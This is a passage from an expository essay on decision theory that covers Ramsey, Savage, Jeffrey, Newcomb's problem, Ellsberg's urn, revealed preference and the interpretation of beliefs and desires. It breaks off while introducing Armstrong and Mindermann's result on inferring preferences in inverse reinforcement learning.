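The traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam can serve as an example again. She does not care whether the number of pigeons on the station roof is odd or even. Suppose one bet sends her to Cardiff if the number is even and otherwise to Amsterdam, a second bet swaps the destinations, and she is indifferent between the bets. If $p$ is her credence that the number is even, and she values bets at their expected utility, then

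$$p\,u(C)+(1-p)\,u(A)=p\,u(A)+(1-p)\,u(C)$$

This simplifies to $(2p-1)(u(C)-u(A))=0$. Cardiff and Amsterdam differ in utility, so $p$ must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give this condition as Ramsey's definition of a credence of one half.

With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, each bet is worth 1/2. If Dublin is exactly as desirable to her as either bet, Dublin is worth 1/2 too. If Bangkok matches a bet that gives her Cardiff when the number is even and Dublin when it is odd, Bangkok is worth 3/4. We can go on halving the gaps until the scale is as fine as we like, and then use it to measure her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a bet that sends her to Cardiff if the sitting member wins a by-election and otherwise to Amsterdam. Her credence that the member will win is then 3/4. (If she cares who wins, we have to include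 the result in each prize, as in "Cardiff, with the member re-elected".)

Ramsey did not give a full proof that the method works. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls Ramsey's theorem somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that does without ethically neutral propositions. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of such numbers and treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency for people who act to maximise expected utility.

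### Savage's six axioms

Leonard Savage proved a complete theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Buchak retells his example of a cook making an omelette who must decide whether to add a sixth egg, which may be rotten.

| | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette |
| Leave it out | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

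Savage defined an act as a function from states to outcomes, that is, a rule that assigns one outcome to every state. Each row of the table is an act. A set of states is an event. The cook's preferences have to cover every row anyone could write down, including those she could never carry out.

Savage defined a person's beliefs about likelihood by which events she would rather bet on. If she would rather win $10 in the event of rain than $10 in the event of snow, he took her to think rain more likely. If her preferences satisfy his six axioms, this definition ranks events consistently, and the ranking can be expressed as numerical probabilities.

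- **P1 (ordering).** Her preferences are complete and transitive, so she can rank every bet, and therefore every event, in a single order.
- **P2 (the sure-thing principle).** If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them does not depend on what that outcome is. This is Savage's version of independence, and it lets us ask what she prefers given that some event happens.
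- **P3 (state neutrality).** She ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state occurs. Without this, a prize might attract her to an event only because it would be more useful there.
- **P4.** The size of the prize does not affect where she stakes it. If she would rather stake $10 on rain than on snow, she would rather stake a bicycle on rain too.
- **P5.** There are at least two acts between which she is not indifferent, since otherwise her choices would reveal nothing.
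- **P6 (non-atomicity).** If she strictly prefers one act to another, she still does after we change the outcome of either act, however drastically, in a sufficiently improbable event. The states must therefore divide into events as improbable as we like.

P6 lets us go from "more likely" to "how likely". We can divide any event by adding coin tosses to the description of the world. Suppose the cook would rather stake a prize on three heads in a row than on the egg being rotten, but would rather stake it on the rotten egg than on four heads in a row. If she thinks all sequences of tosses are equally likely, her credence that the egg is rotten lies between 1/16 and 1/8, and longer sequences will narrow the range further.

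Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all six axioms, there is exactly one probability function $P$, and a utility function $u$ that is unique up to positive linear transformation, such that for any acts $f$ and $g$

$$f\preceq g\iff\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i))\le\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(g(s_i))$$

Once he had the probabilities, he could treat acts as lotteries and get the utilities from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An observer who had seen enough of the walker's choices could then tell whether she left her umbrella at home because she thought rain unlikely or because she didn't mind getting wet.

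It is less clear that believing an event likely is the same as being willing to stake a prize on it. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. By Savage's definition, she considers every event equally likely, though she could surely believe that rain is more likely than an earthquake. P5 excludes her from the theorem but does not make the definition correct in her case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more moderate view is that comparative beliefs give rise to these preferences but are not identical to them.

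### Impossible acts and unsuitable states

P3 fails for many ordinary prizes. Suppose the prize is an umbrella, worth 10 to someone if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, and her credence in rain is 0.2. Staking the umbrella on rain is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, and staking it on dry weather is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She therefore stakes it on rain, and an observer applying Savage's definition would wrongly conclude that she thinks rain is more likely than dry weather.

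The remedy is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in dry weather" are different prizes. But Savage's acts include every assignment of outcomes to states, so one of them yields an umbrella in the rain in the state where it does not rain. The cook's table has the same problem. Three outcomes and two states allow nine acts, and she can perform only two of them. One of the other seven gives her a good six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good. It is hard to see what it would mean to have a preference for or against that act.

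The theorem needs the nonsensical rows because her preferences are not rich enough to fix her credences without them. Adding detail to make P3 plausible creates more of these rows. James Dreier has argued that this problem is not so important. Even so, an observer could never collect all the evidence that Savage's method requires, since nobody can offer people impossible acts.

The other difficulty concerns the states. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 10 to her, failing is worth 0, and studying subtracts 2 whether she passes or fails.

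| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 2 in each column, but this does not show that she should not study, because studying makes passing more likely. Savage's formula gives each state a single probability, so it works only if the states do not depend on what she does. To use it here, we would need other states, such as "she can pass the exam only if she studies".

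States that do not depend on the choice usually exist, but identifying them takes knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a smoker wondering whether to quit. He would naturally divide the possibilities by how long he lives, but that depends on whether he quits, so Savage would have him divide them by how his body is disposed to react to smoking. An observer who hopes to find out what the smoker believes must therefore already know some of his beliefs, namely which states he thinks are independent of his choice, to set up the table properly.

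### Jeffrey's propositions

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided these difficulties by dropping the division between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, people have both beliefs and desires about propositions. We can ask how likely someone thinks rain is tomorrow, and how welcome the news of it would be to them. An act is a proposition that the person can make true.

To find how desirable a proposition $p$ is, divide it into the different ways $p_1, p_2, \dots$ in which it could be true, and weight the desirability of each by its probability given $p$:

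$$Des(p)=\sum_i Des(p_i)\cdot P(p_i\mid p)$$

Suppose the student's credence that she will pass is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.4 given that she does not. Studying is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. She can describe her decision as she sees it and still get the right answer. She also doesn't need preferences about impossible things, because the theory covers only propositions to which she gives a probability above zero.

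The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory, which has two distinctive axioms. The first, averaging, requires that if p and q cannot both be true, "p or q" is never better than both or worse than both. The second, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. The test starts with two propositions that the agent finds equally desirable and joins each, using "or", to the same more desirable third proposition. If the two combinations are equally desirable, the original propositions must be equally probable, since otherwise the third proposition would make up a larger share of the probability in the combination with the less probable one. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition is used. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it", though the reasoning behind the test seems sound enough.

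Bolker's theorem guarantees that some pair of probability and desirability functions fits a person's preferences, but it does not usually guarantee that the pair is unique. The numbers below describe a person thinking about tomorrow's weather, with the desirability of her overall prospects set at 0.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Desirability of rain | −3 | −2.31 |
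| Credence in dry weather | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Desirability of dry weather | 2 | 2.50 |

We get the second description by multiplying each probability by $1-0.1\,Des$ and dividing each desirability by the same factor. As long as none of her prospects has a desirability of 10 or more, we can convert her attitudes to every other proposition in the same way, and the two descriptions will agree about all her preferences. Yet she expects a dry day on the first description, while on the second she expects rain and minds it less.

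Perhaps for this reason, economists who think that behaviour reveals only preferences have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce thinks we should expect this result, because reasonable conditions on preference are too weak to fix a person's beliefs. He would add separate conditions on her comparative beliefs. Richard Bradley gets a unique probability function by also having her rank conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match will be off". Either way, an observer needs to know more than her preferences among plain facts to work out her beliefs.

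### Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey's formula works for the student because studying is both evidence that she will pass and a cause of her passing. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) describes a case, invented by the physicist William Newcomb, in which a choice is evidence of an outcome it does not cause. A woman may take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, or left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

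| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever she chooses, and her utilities equal dollars. Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of each prediction given her act:

$$\text{One box: } 0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 0=990{,}000$$
$$\text{Both boxes: } 0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000$$

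So she should take one box. The formula favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now can change that. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. A friend who could see into the closed box would always advise her to take both.

Robert Stalnaker proposed a formula that fits this reasoning in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. It replaces the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would hold if she performed the act, written $P(A>S_i)$:

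$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(A>S_i)\,u(A\wedge S_i)$$

Her act has no influence on the prediction, so the probability that the million would be there is $q$ whichever she chooses. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q+1{,}000$. Philosophers call this way of calculating causal decision theory, and Jeffrey's version evidential decision theory.

Buchak explains that the causal formula depends on reading "if I took one box" correctly. The chooser might reason backwards, thinking that if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there, which leads back to the evidential answer. The causal theorist holds the past fixed and asks only what the chooser's act would change.

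The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that if nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true nor false that the coin would have landed heads. The formula then lacks a probability it needs. Lewis therefore defined states as complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts, and gave each hypothesis an ordinary probability. This is close to Savage's theory, which gives causal answers if we choose states that the agent's acts cannot influence.

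The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who walks away with $1 million could have had another $1,000. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a more general argument for the evidential side. If Jeffrey's formula measures how desirable an act is to someone, causal theorists have to accept that a rational person sometimes picks the less desirable of two acts. They can answer that being good news is only one kind of desirability, and the wrong kind to choose by.

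The causal answer looks stronger in medical cases. Suppose a gene causes both a heart disease and a craving for salted almonds, and the almonds do no harm. Eating them is evidence that a person has the gene, so abstaining may rank higher under Jeffrey's formula, even though it cannot change her genes. If she knows that her diet makes no difference to the disease, she also could not intend to protect her heart by abstaining.

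Ellery Eells defended the evidential theory against such cases with what is called the tickle defence. The woman can already feel the craving, he would say, and once she takes that into account, eating the almonds is no further evidence about her genes. Similarly, if she knows the beliefs and desires the predictor used, her choice adds nothing to what she knows about the prediction, and Jeffrey's formula also favours taking both boxes. Lewis and others object that people may not know their own beliefs and desires well enough. Simon Huttegger notes that the two theories can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does.

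Someone who expects to meet the predictor has good reason to become the kind of person who takes one box, because the predictor will then put the million in it. A causal theorist can call that preparation rational and still hold that the person should take both boxes once they are in front of her. She may have been irrational not to prepare, but that is a separate question from what she should choose now. *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

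Causal decision theory also has problems. A man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him at midnight, either there or in Aleppo, and that Death is good at predicting where he will be. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is evidence that he would be safer in the other. Neither decision is ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best on the supposition that he has made it. Tossing a coin would be ratifiable if Death cannot predict the toss.

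Andy Egan describes an assassin who is about to shoot but knows that pulling the trigger is evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. If he thinks the lesion unlikely before he decides, shooting may score highest on the basic causal formula, which Egan considers a mistake. A test of ratifiability would take the evidence into account, but nobody has settled what to do when no option passes or when several do. Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argued in 2024 that the available solutions are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

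In all these cases someone treats her own choice as evidence, and Isaac Levi denies that she can do so while she is still deciding. He holds that a person who is deliberating has no credences about which act she will perform, so both theories rest on a mistake. Joyce replies that she can have credences about her acts, as about anything else, though we can't measure them with bets because offering a bet might change what she does.

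### Ellsberg's urn

Every theory in this section so far gives the agent precise credences. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, found that some reasonable people make choices that no precise credences fit. In one version of his experiment, described on EconPort, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and people choose between bets that pay $100 or nothing.

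| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In each case they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference means that $P(\text{red})>P(\text{black})$. The second means that $P(\text{black})+P(\text{yellow})>P(\text{red})+P(\text{yellow})$, so $P(\text{black})>P(\text{red})$, which contradicts the first. The yellow column is the same within each pair, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle, as the Allais preferences do.

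Buchak's risk function does not explain these choices. A person who uses it still prefers whichever bet is more likely to pay $100, so she would need the same contradictory probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that we cannot infer meaningful probabilities from these choices, even approximately. But he described the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. People act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst.

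One way to make sense of this is to represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Her set might include a function for each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60. Under the maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, she calculates each bet's expected utility for every function in the set and chooses the bet whose lowest value is highest. If utilities equal dollars, the lowest values are about $33 for red against $0 for black, and about $33 for red or yellow against $67 for black or yellow. The rule therefore recommends the choices Ellsberg described.

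Maxmin can also be far too cautious. Suppose she learns that the urn contains at least 29 black balls and perhaps as many as 60. The lowest value for black is now about $32, so by maxmin she should still bet on red, even though black might be twice as likely. A variant of the rule averages the lowest and highest values, giving more weight to the lowest the more cautious or pessimistic she is. With her original set of probability functions, she makes Ellsberg's choices whenever the lowest value has more than half the weight. Other theorists apply maxmin only to the probability functions in which she has enough confidence, but then they have to explain how to measure confidence.

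The bakery's mechanic had a credence of exactly 0.05 that the brake line would fail, but his evidence may not have supported so precise a figure. If it allowed any figure from 0.02 to 0.2, passing the van was worth between 9.8 and 8 by his own utilities, against 9 for staying to replace the line. Under maxmin he would have stayed, because the worst value for passing the van, 8, is less than 9. So even someone who accepts the mechanic's selfish utilities could criticise him for acting on a figure that his evidence did not support.

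### Incomplete preferences

Utilities can be imprecise for similar reasons. Suppose an official has no settled view about whether to help two people learn to read or two people reach the age of sixty. We can represent her with two utility functions. One gives literacy 10 and longevity 8, and the other reverses these values. On a common rule, she may choose an option unless some alternative has at least as high an expected utility under both functions and a higher one under at least one. She may therefore choose either programme, and if she picks literacy, an observer who concludes that she prefers it will be wrong.

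An extra dollar would not settle the matter for her, so she is not simply indifferent. Caspar Hare raised a puzzle about preferences like these. Suppose someone tosses a coin, out of her sight, to decide which of two sealed envelopes will pay for the reading programme and which for the health programme, and then adds a dollar to the left envelope. The left envelope has the higher expected utility under both utility functions, since each envelope is equally likely to pay for either programme and only the left has the extra dollar. But she knows that if she could see how the coin had landed, she would have no preference between the envelopes. It seems odd that she must prefer the left one merely because she can't see the result.

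Some philosophers take such puzzles as a reason to think that rational preferences must be complete. The alternative is to accept that what she should choose without the information can differ from what she would be permitted to choose with it, whatever it turned out to be.

### Possibilities the agent has not considered

Even a set of probability functions covers only the states and outcomes that someone has listed. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory calls unawareness a challenge for all existing normative theories of choice. Savage's theory, for instance, does not specify whether the list contains every logical possibility, those an outside modeller recognises, or those the agent recognises. If the theory is to describe the agent's reasoning, the list should be her own, and it may be incomplete.

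If she doesn't suspect that anything is missing, the gap cannot affect her reasoning until she discovers it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule for what to do then, called reverse Bayesianism. When she becomes aware of a new possibility, she should keep the ratios between her credences in the old ones. Suppose a doctor has narrowed a patient's illness down to two diseases, with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and then hears of a third. If she gives the third a credence of 0.5, her credences in the first two should fall to 0.4 and 0.1, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

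Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson have criticised the rule, while Bradley and Joe Roussos have defended similar principles. The rule seems too rigid as a general requirement, because hearing of the third disease may make the doctor see the patient's symptoms differently, which could reasonably change how the first two compare.

Often a person suspects that she has missed something. She can then add a state for "something I haven't thought of" and try to judge how likely and how bad it is. Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest that she can learn from how often such surprises have happened to her before. Chloé de Canson argued in 2024 that she should always give a positive probability to having missed something relevant. Steele and Stefánsson think that these judgements may not differ in kind from her others, since people often have a poor grasp even of the possibilities they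 list.

What an agent could foresee therefore depends partly on which states she was aware of. The bakery mechanic's table had a column for the brake line failing. Suppose a trainee had inspected the van instead, and it had never occurred to him that a brake line could wear through. His table would have no such column, and passing the van would clearly be best by his own credences and utilities. We could add the column and calculate what he should have done, but that would be a different decision from the one he thought he faced. Whether he should have known about worn brake lines depends on his training and on what he had agreed to check, which neither table includes.

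## From 1957: inferring beliefs and desires from choices

In the tables so far, the credences and values were given and the choice followed from them. An observer who sees the walker set out with an umbrella knows her choice and must infer her credences and values. If getting soaked is worth 0 to her and staying dry with free hands is worth 10, going without the umbrella has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is her credence in rain. Her choice fits any value for carrying the umbrella greater than this. She might have a credence of 0.4 and value carrying it at 7, since going without would be worth 6, or a credence of 0.2 and value carrying it at 8.5, since going without would be worth 8.

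The same problem affects how we judge the bakery's mechanic. If we measure the badness of the accident in lost hours, he will pass the van whenever his credence in a brake failure, multiplied by that badness, is less than 1. He may put the risk at 5 per cent and count the stallholder's injury as equal to ten lost hours, which is callous. Or he may count it as equal to a thousand lost hours and put the risk below one in a thousand, which is a strange belief about a worn brake line he has just looked at. We can't tell from his decision alone whether he is callous or has a strange belief about the risk.

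More choices help rule out explanations. If the walker would rather stake $10 on rain than on drawing a spade from a full pack, her credence in rain is above 1/4, and the explanation that gave her a credence of 0.2 is wrong. Ramsey and Savage showed that enough choices of this kind would determine all her credences and utilities if she maximises expected utility.

### An experiment with small change

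In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried the method on nineteen students. They reported the results in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955) and then in the book *Decision Making* (1957).

The experimenters first needed an event that the students thought exactly as likely to happen as not. They had dice made with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, and the students had no preference between the syllables. They did not use a coin because some students preferred to bet on heads. They then assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and a utility of 1 to winning 6 cents, and looked for the sums of money that had utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5 for each student.

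For one student, earlier choices had shown that winning 11 cents was worth about 3. He then chose between these gambles for different values of *x*.

| | First syllable | Second syllable |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | lose 4¢ | win *x* |
| Option 2 | win 6¢ | win 11¢ |

The chances are equal, so he should be indifferent when the utilities in each row have the same sum:

$$-1+u(x)=1+3,\quad\text{so } u(x)=5$$

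He took option 2 when *x* was 14 cents or less and option 1 when it was 18 cents or more, so a sum between those amounts had a utility of 5 for him. Someone who cared only about expected money would have switched at 21 cents.

An experimenter can always find some sum that balances a pair of gambles, so these numbers alone don't show that the student has a utility function. They must also predict further choices. For instance, a gamble between the sums worth −3 and 5 should be worth as much to the student as a gamble between the sums worth −1 and 3. For fifteen of the nineteen students, all the predictions held, within the accuracy of the method and leaving aside offers of a sure thing. Of the other four, two did not want to gamble with their pay, and two were tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically. Only 20 of the 60 intervals that the experimenters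 found included the sum that a maximiser of expected money would have given, so utility was not simply equivalent to money.

Once they had measured the utilities, they could measure credences. Seven students bet on one side of a four-sided die, which the experimenter described as perfectly fair. Five of them gave consistent answers across three sets of prizes, and for four of those five, the measured range for their credence was entirely below 1/4. One student's credence was between 0.17 and 0.18. An observer who assumed that the students believed the official odds would have got their utilities wrong.

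Eight students repeated the utility test days or weeks later. In 42 of 48 comparisons the new interval overlapped the old one, and four of the six failures came from one student who had some difficulty with the language.

These are good results for so strict a test, though they come from a short session of simple gambles for a few cents. People do not always make the same choice from the same options. The theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage leave this out, but *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from it. Davidson and colleagues described their task as detecting and measuring dispositions to choose. They claimed that people choose "as if" they were trying to maximise expected utility, and made no claim about what the students were thinking.

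### Preference as nothing but choice

Economists who hold the theory of revealed preference go further and think that preferences are nothing more than dispositions to choose. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, in what Buchak calls the heyday of behaviourism. It leaves no gap between a person's preferences and the evidence about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also makes preferences automatically complete, because someone faced with two options has to do something.

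The theory has to treat every choice as revealing a preference, including choices people regret at once. Suppose a man with a nut allergy takes a slice of cake, unaware that it contains almonds. If we describe what he chose as cake with almonds, the theory implies that he prefers a trip to hospital to going without cake. To avoid that conclusion, we have to describe the choice as he saw it, which means relying on the beliefs that the theory was meant to do without.

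Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended revealed preference, at least for empirical economics. An economist forecasting umbrella sales may not need to know why people buy umbrellas, but anyone judging whether the mechanic was callous or deluded needs to know why he passed the van.

### Interpreting a stranger

A student's choice of a gamble gave Davidson useful evidence only if the student had understood the offer, so the experimenters relied on knowing what he took their words to mean. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson considered an interpreter who lacks this knowledge and must work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and language at the same time. Buchak notes that the title plays on "radical translation", a phrase from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

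The interpreter's main evidence is which sentences the stranger accepts as true, and in what circumstances. If he accepts a sentence whenever it rains nearby and rejects it whenever it is dry, the sentence probably means that it is raining. But it could mean that it is dry, if he is always wrong about the weather. Davidson excluded such readings with a principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the stranger as mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought a fully informed interpreter could find out everything there is to know about someone's beliefs. On this view, two interpretations that fit all the evidence equally well describe the same facts in different terms, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

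David Lewis replied in 1974 with a paper of the same name. He supposed that the interpreter knew every physical fact about the person, including facts about his brain and history, and asked what would determine the person's beliefs and desires. One of his constraints, the Rationalization Principle, requires the attributed beliefs and desires to give the person good reasons for what he does, which Lewis spelled out as maximising expected utility. According to Buchak, Lewis treated the principle as close to a truth about the meanings of words, so that anyone who could not be interpreted in this way would have no beliefs or desires. Lewis was also more of a realist than Davidson, because he took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour and that we identify by their causal roles.

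Under Lewis's own principle of charity, we should represent a person as believing what he ought to believe on his evidence and wanting what he ought to want. The mechanic's case shows that these aims can conflict. If we credit him with a reasonable belief about the brake line, say a 5 per cent risk, he cannot have counted the injury as worse than twenty lost hours. If we credit him with decent desires, we have to attribute an absurd belief to him. The principle does not determine which to prefer, although people who know that he had just inspected the line will probably credit him with the reasonable belief rather than the decent desires.

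The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a method that needs less evidence. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he argued that we could calculate a chess-playing computer's next move from its electronics or its program, but that usually the only practical way to predict it is to assume that the machine wants to win, knows the position and will make the best move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. We need to know only the thing's situation and what it does, and we assume that it is as rational as its purposes require.

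In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really does have them. He compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. There are facts about where an object's centre of gravity is, even though nobody expects to find it by cutting the object open. Dennett did not think his criterion included a lectern, although we could say that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the right place. He argued that we learn nothing from saying so, because we could already predict that the lectern would not move. We would lose most of our predictions about a person or a chess computer if we stopped attributing beliefs and desires to them.

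That answer makes belief depend partly on how useful a description is, while critics of Dennett have thought that it should depend on what is inside the system. A thermostat is an awkward case. It turns the heating on when the room is cold, and Dennett was willing to call it a very simple believer. Lewis's approach at least lets us also examine whether any of the thermostat's inner states play the role that beliefs play in us.

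### People who break the rules

Buchak points out a tension in using expected utility to interpret people. The interpreter treats anyone who does not maximise it as unintelligible, but real people often fail to maximise it and are still intelligible.

Her solution is to interpret a person's preferences as a whole. We find the set of preferences that satisfies the axioms and is nearest to the person's actual preferences, then infer the person's beliefs and desires from that set. For example, a car buyer might pay $200 more for a car with a radio but refuse to pay $200 to have one installed. If her other choices suggest that she would rather have the $200 than the radio, her mistake was paying extra for it at the dealer's. Without an interpretation, we could only say that her preferences conflict.

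"Nearest" might mean changing as few preferences as possible, keeping the values she would endorse when thinking clearly, or fitting best with what she says. The method also always produces consistent beliefs and desires, so it hides any inconsistency in hers, though such inconsistency seems possible. Buchak suggests that we might use one privileged group of choices, such as small bets, to measure her beliefs. If her preferences cluster around two consistent sets, we might say that she is of two minds.

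Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011, on empirical grounds, that the method fails. They said people do not come close enough to maximising expected utility for us to attribute an idealised maximiser's attitudes to them. Buchak answers that action may still aim at being rational even if expected utility theory is wrong about what rationality requires. If people come closer to following some other rule, and that rule is the rational one, interpreters should use it instead. This saves the general strategy, but an interpreter has to know which rule is right before she can say what anyone believes.

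### Rival numbers for the same preferences

Even when a person's preferences are perfectly consistent, we cannot always infer their beliefs from them. In Jeffrey's theory, as we have seen, one set of preferences can fit both a person who expects rain and a person who expects a dry day. Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that preferences also leave open which rule a person follows. He described someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility, but who has the same preferences as someone who does.

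For example, on the usual description, the walker has credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather, so going without the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her. On a rival description, her degrees of belief are the squares of those numbers, 0.16 and 0.36, which do not add up to 1. But she evaluates an act by multiplying each utility by the square root of her degree of belief. Going without is still worth √0.36 × 10 = 6, and every other choice also comes out the same.

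Whether this is only a change of units depends on what the numbers are supposed to describe. Buchak distinguishes two questions here. One is whether preferences define a person's utilities or only help us discover them. The other is whether utilities correspond to anything real in the person's mind.

Someone who thinks that we discover utilities has to take Zynda's case seriously, because on this view there is a fact about which description is true, and the walker's choices do not reveal it. A representation theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits her preferences, so this view also needs a further principle to connect that function with the strength of her actual desires. A formalist, who thinks that utilities are only a convenient way to record preferences, can pick whichever description is easier to use. But formalists have no reason to interpret anyone, since on their view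 there is nothing to discover.

Functionalists take a middle position. They hold that a desire is a real psychological state, and that it is a desire partly because of its role in producing preferences. Zynda's case troubles them less if the two descriptions assign the same roles to the same states. If the walker's brain really stored one set of numbers and took their square roots, a functionalist could regard the roots as her credences, because they guide her choices.

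The agent Eriksson and Hájek described in 2007, who is indifferent to everything, is harder for functionalists to account for, because his beliefs never affect his preferences. One reply is that his beliefs would guide him if he came to want something. But giving him desires might change what he believes, as when people talk themselves into expecting what they hope for, so the choices he would then make may not reveal his present beliefs. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should treat degrees of belief as basic rather than define them by preferences. Lewis's interpreter can also use evidence other than choices. She can see that the man is standing under black clouds with his eyes open, and charity permits her to attribute to him the belief that his evidence supports.

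### Redescribing the outcomes

An interpreter also has to decide how a person sees her options. John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, which bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he does not want to be a coward.

His preferences run in a circle, as they did for the woman choosing between three cars, yet we easily understand him. Broome's remedy is again to describe the outcomes more fully, so that staying at home instead of going to Rome counts as a different outcome from staying at home instead of going climbing.

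If an interpreter may do this for every choice, no two choices can conflict, and the axioms rule nothing out. Buchak shows that this undermines interpretation as well as criticism. Maurice can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, so the interpreter has to make up a preference between them. Depending on which preference the interpreter makes up, he will attribute different beliefs and desires to Maurice, and what Maurice prefers in one setting no longer helps us predict what he will do in another.

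Several philosophers have therefore proposed rules for when two outcomes count as different. Broome counts them as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier does so if the person actually prefers one to the other, and Philip Pettit if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid. If Maurice dislikes being a coward, Pettit's rule counts the outcomes as different, so his preferences are not inconsistent. Under Broome's rule, we first have to decide whether it is rational to care about being a coward.

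Each of these rules has a drawback. Under Broome's rule, the interpreter uses her own view of what is reasonable as part of her evidence about what Maurice thinks, which departs from Hume's idea that desires are neither reasonable nor unreasonable. To apply Dreier's or Pettit's rule, the interpreter must already know a good deal about Maurice's mind, which is what she was trying to find out.

Francesco Guala accepts that preferences can always be made to fit expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, the theory is an organising principle for describing what people believe and want, rather than a test they could fail. This seems right about how interpreters use the theory, but it leaves them with too many descriptions to choose from. The encyclopedia mentions another possible constraint. Interpreters could look for the description that best balances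 fit with simplicity across all of a person's preferences, as scientists usually do when choosing between theories that fit the same data.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a general preference for simplicity does not solve the problem. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research in which a program observes what a person does and tries to infer what she wants, usually so that it can help her get it.

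They split the explanation of her behaviour into two parts. A reward function $R$ represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner $p$, which contains all her skill, biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into her policy $\pi$, the action she takes in each situation, so $p(R)=\pi$. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. His only task is to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

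Suppose the walker carries her umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30 per cent. All these explanations fit.

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Weighs the risk of rain sensibly | To be dry, with her hands free |
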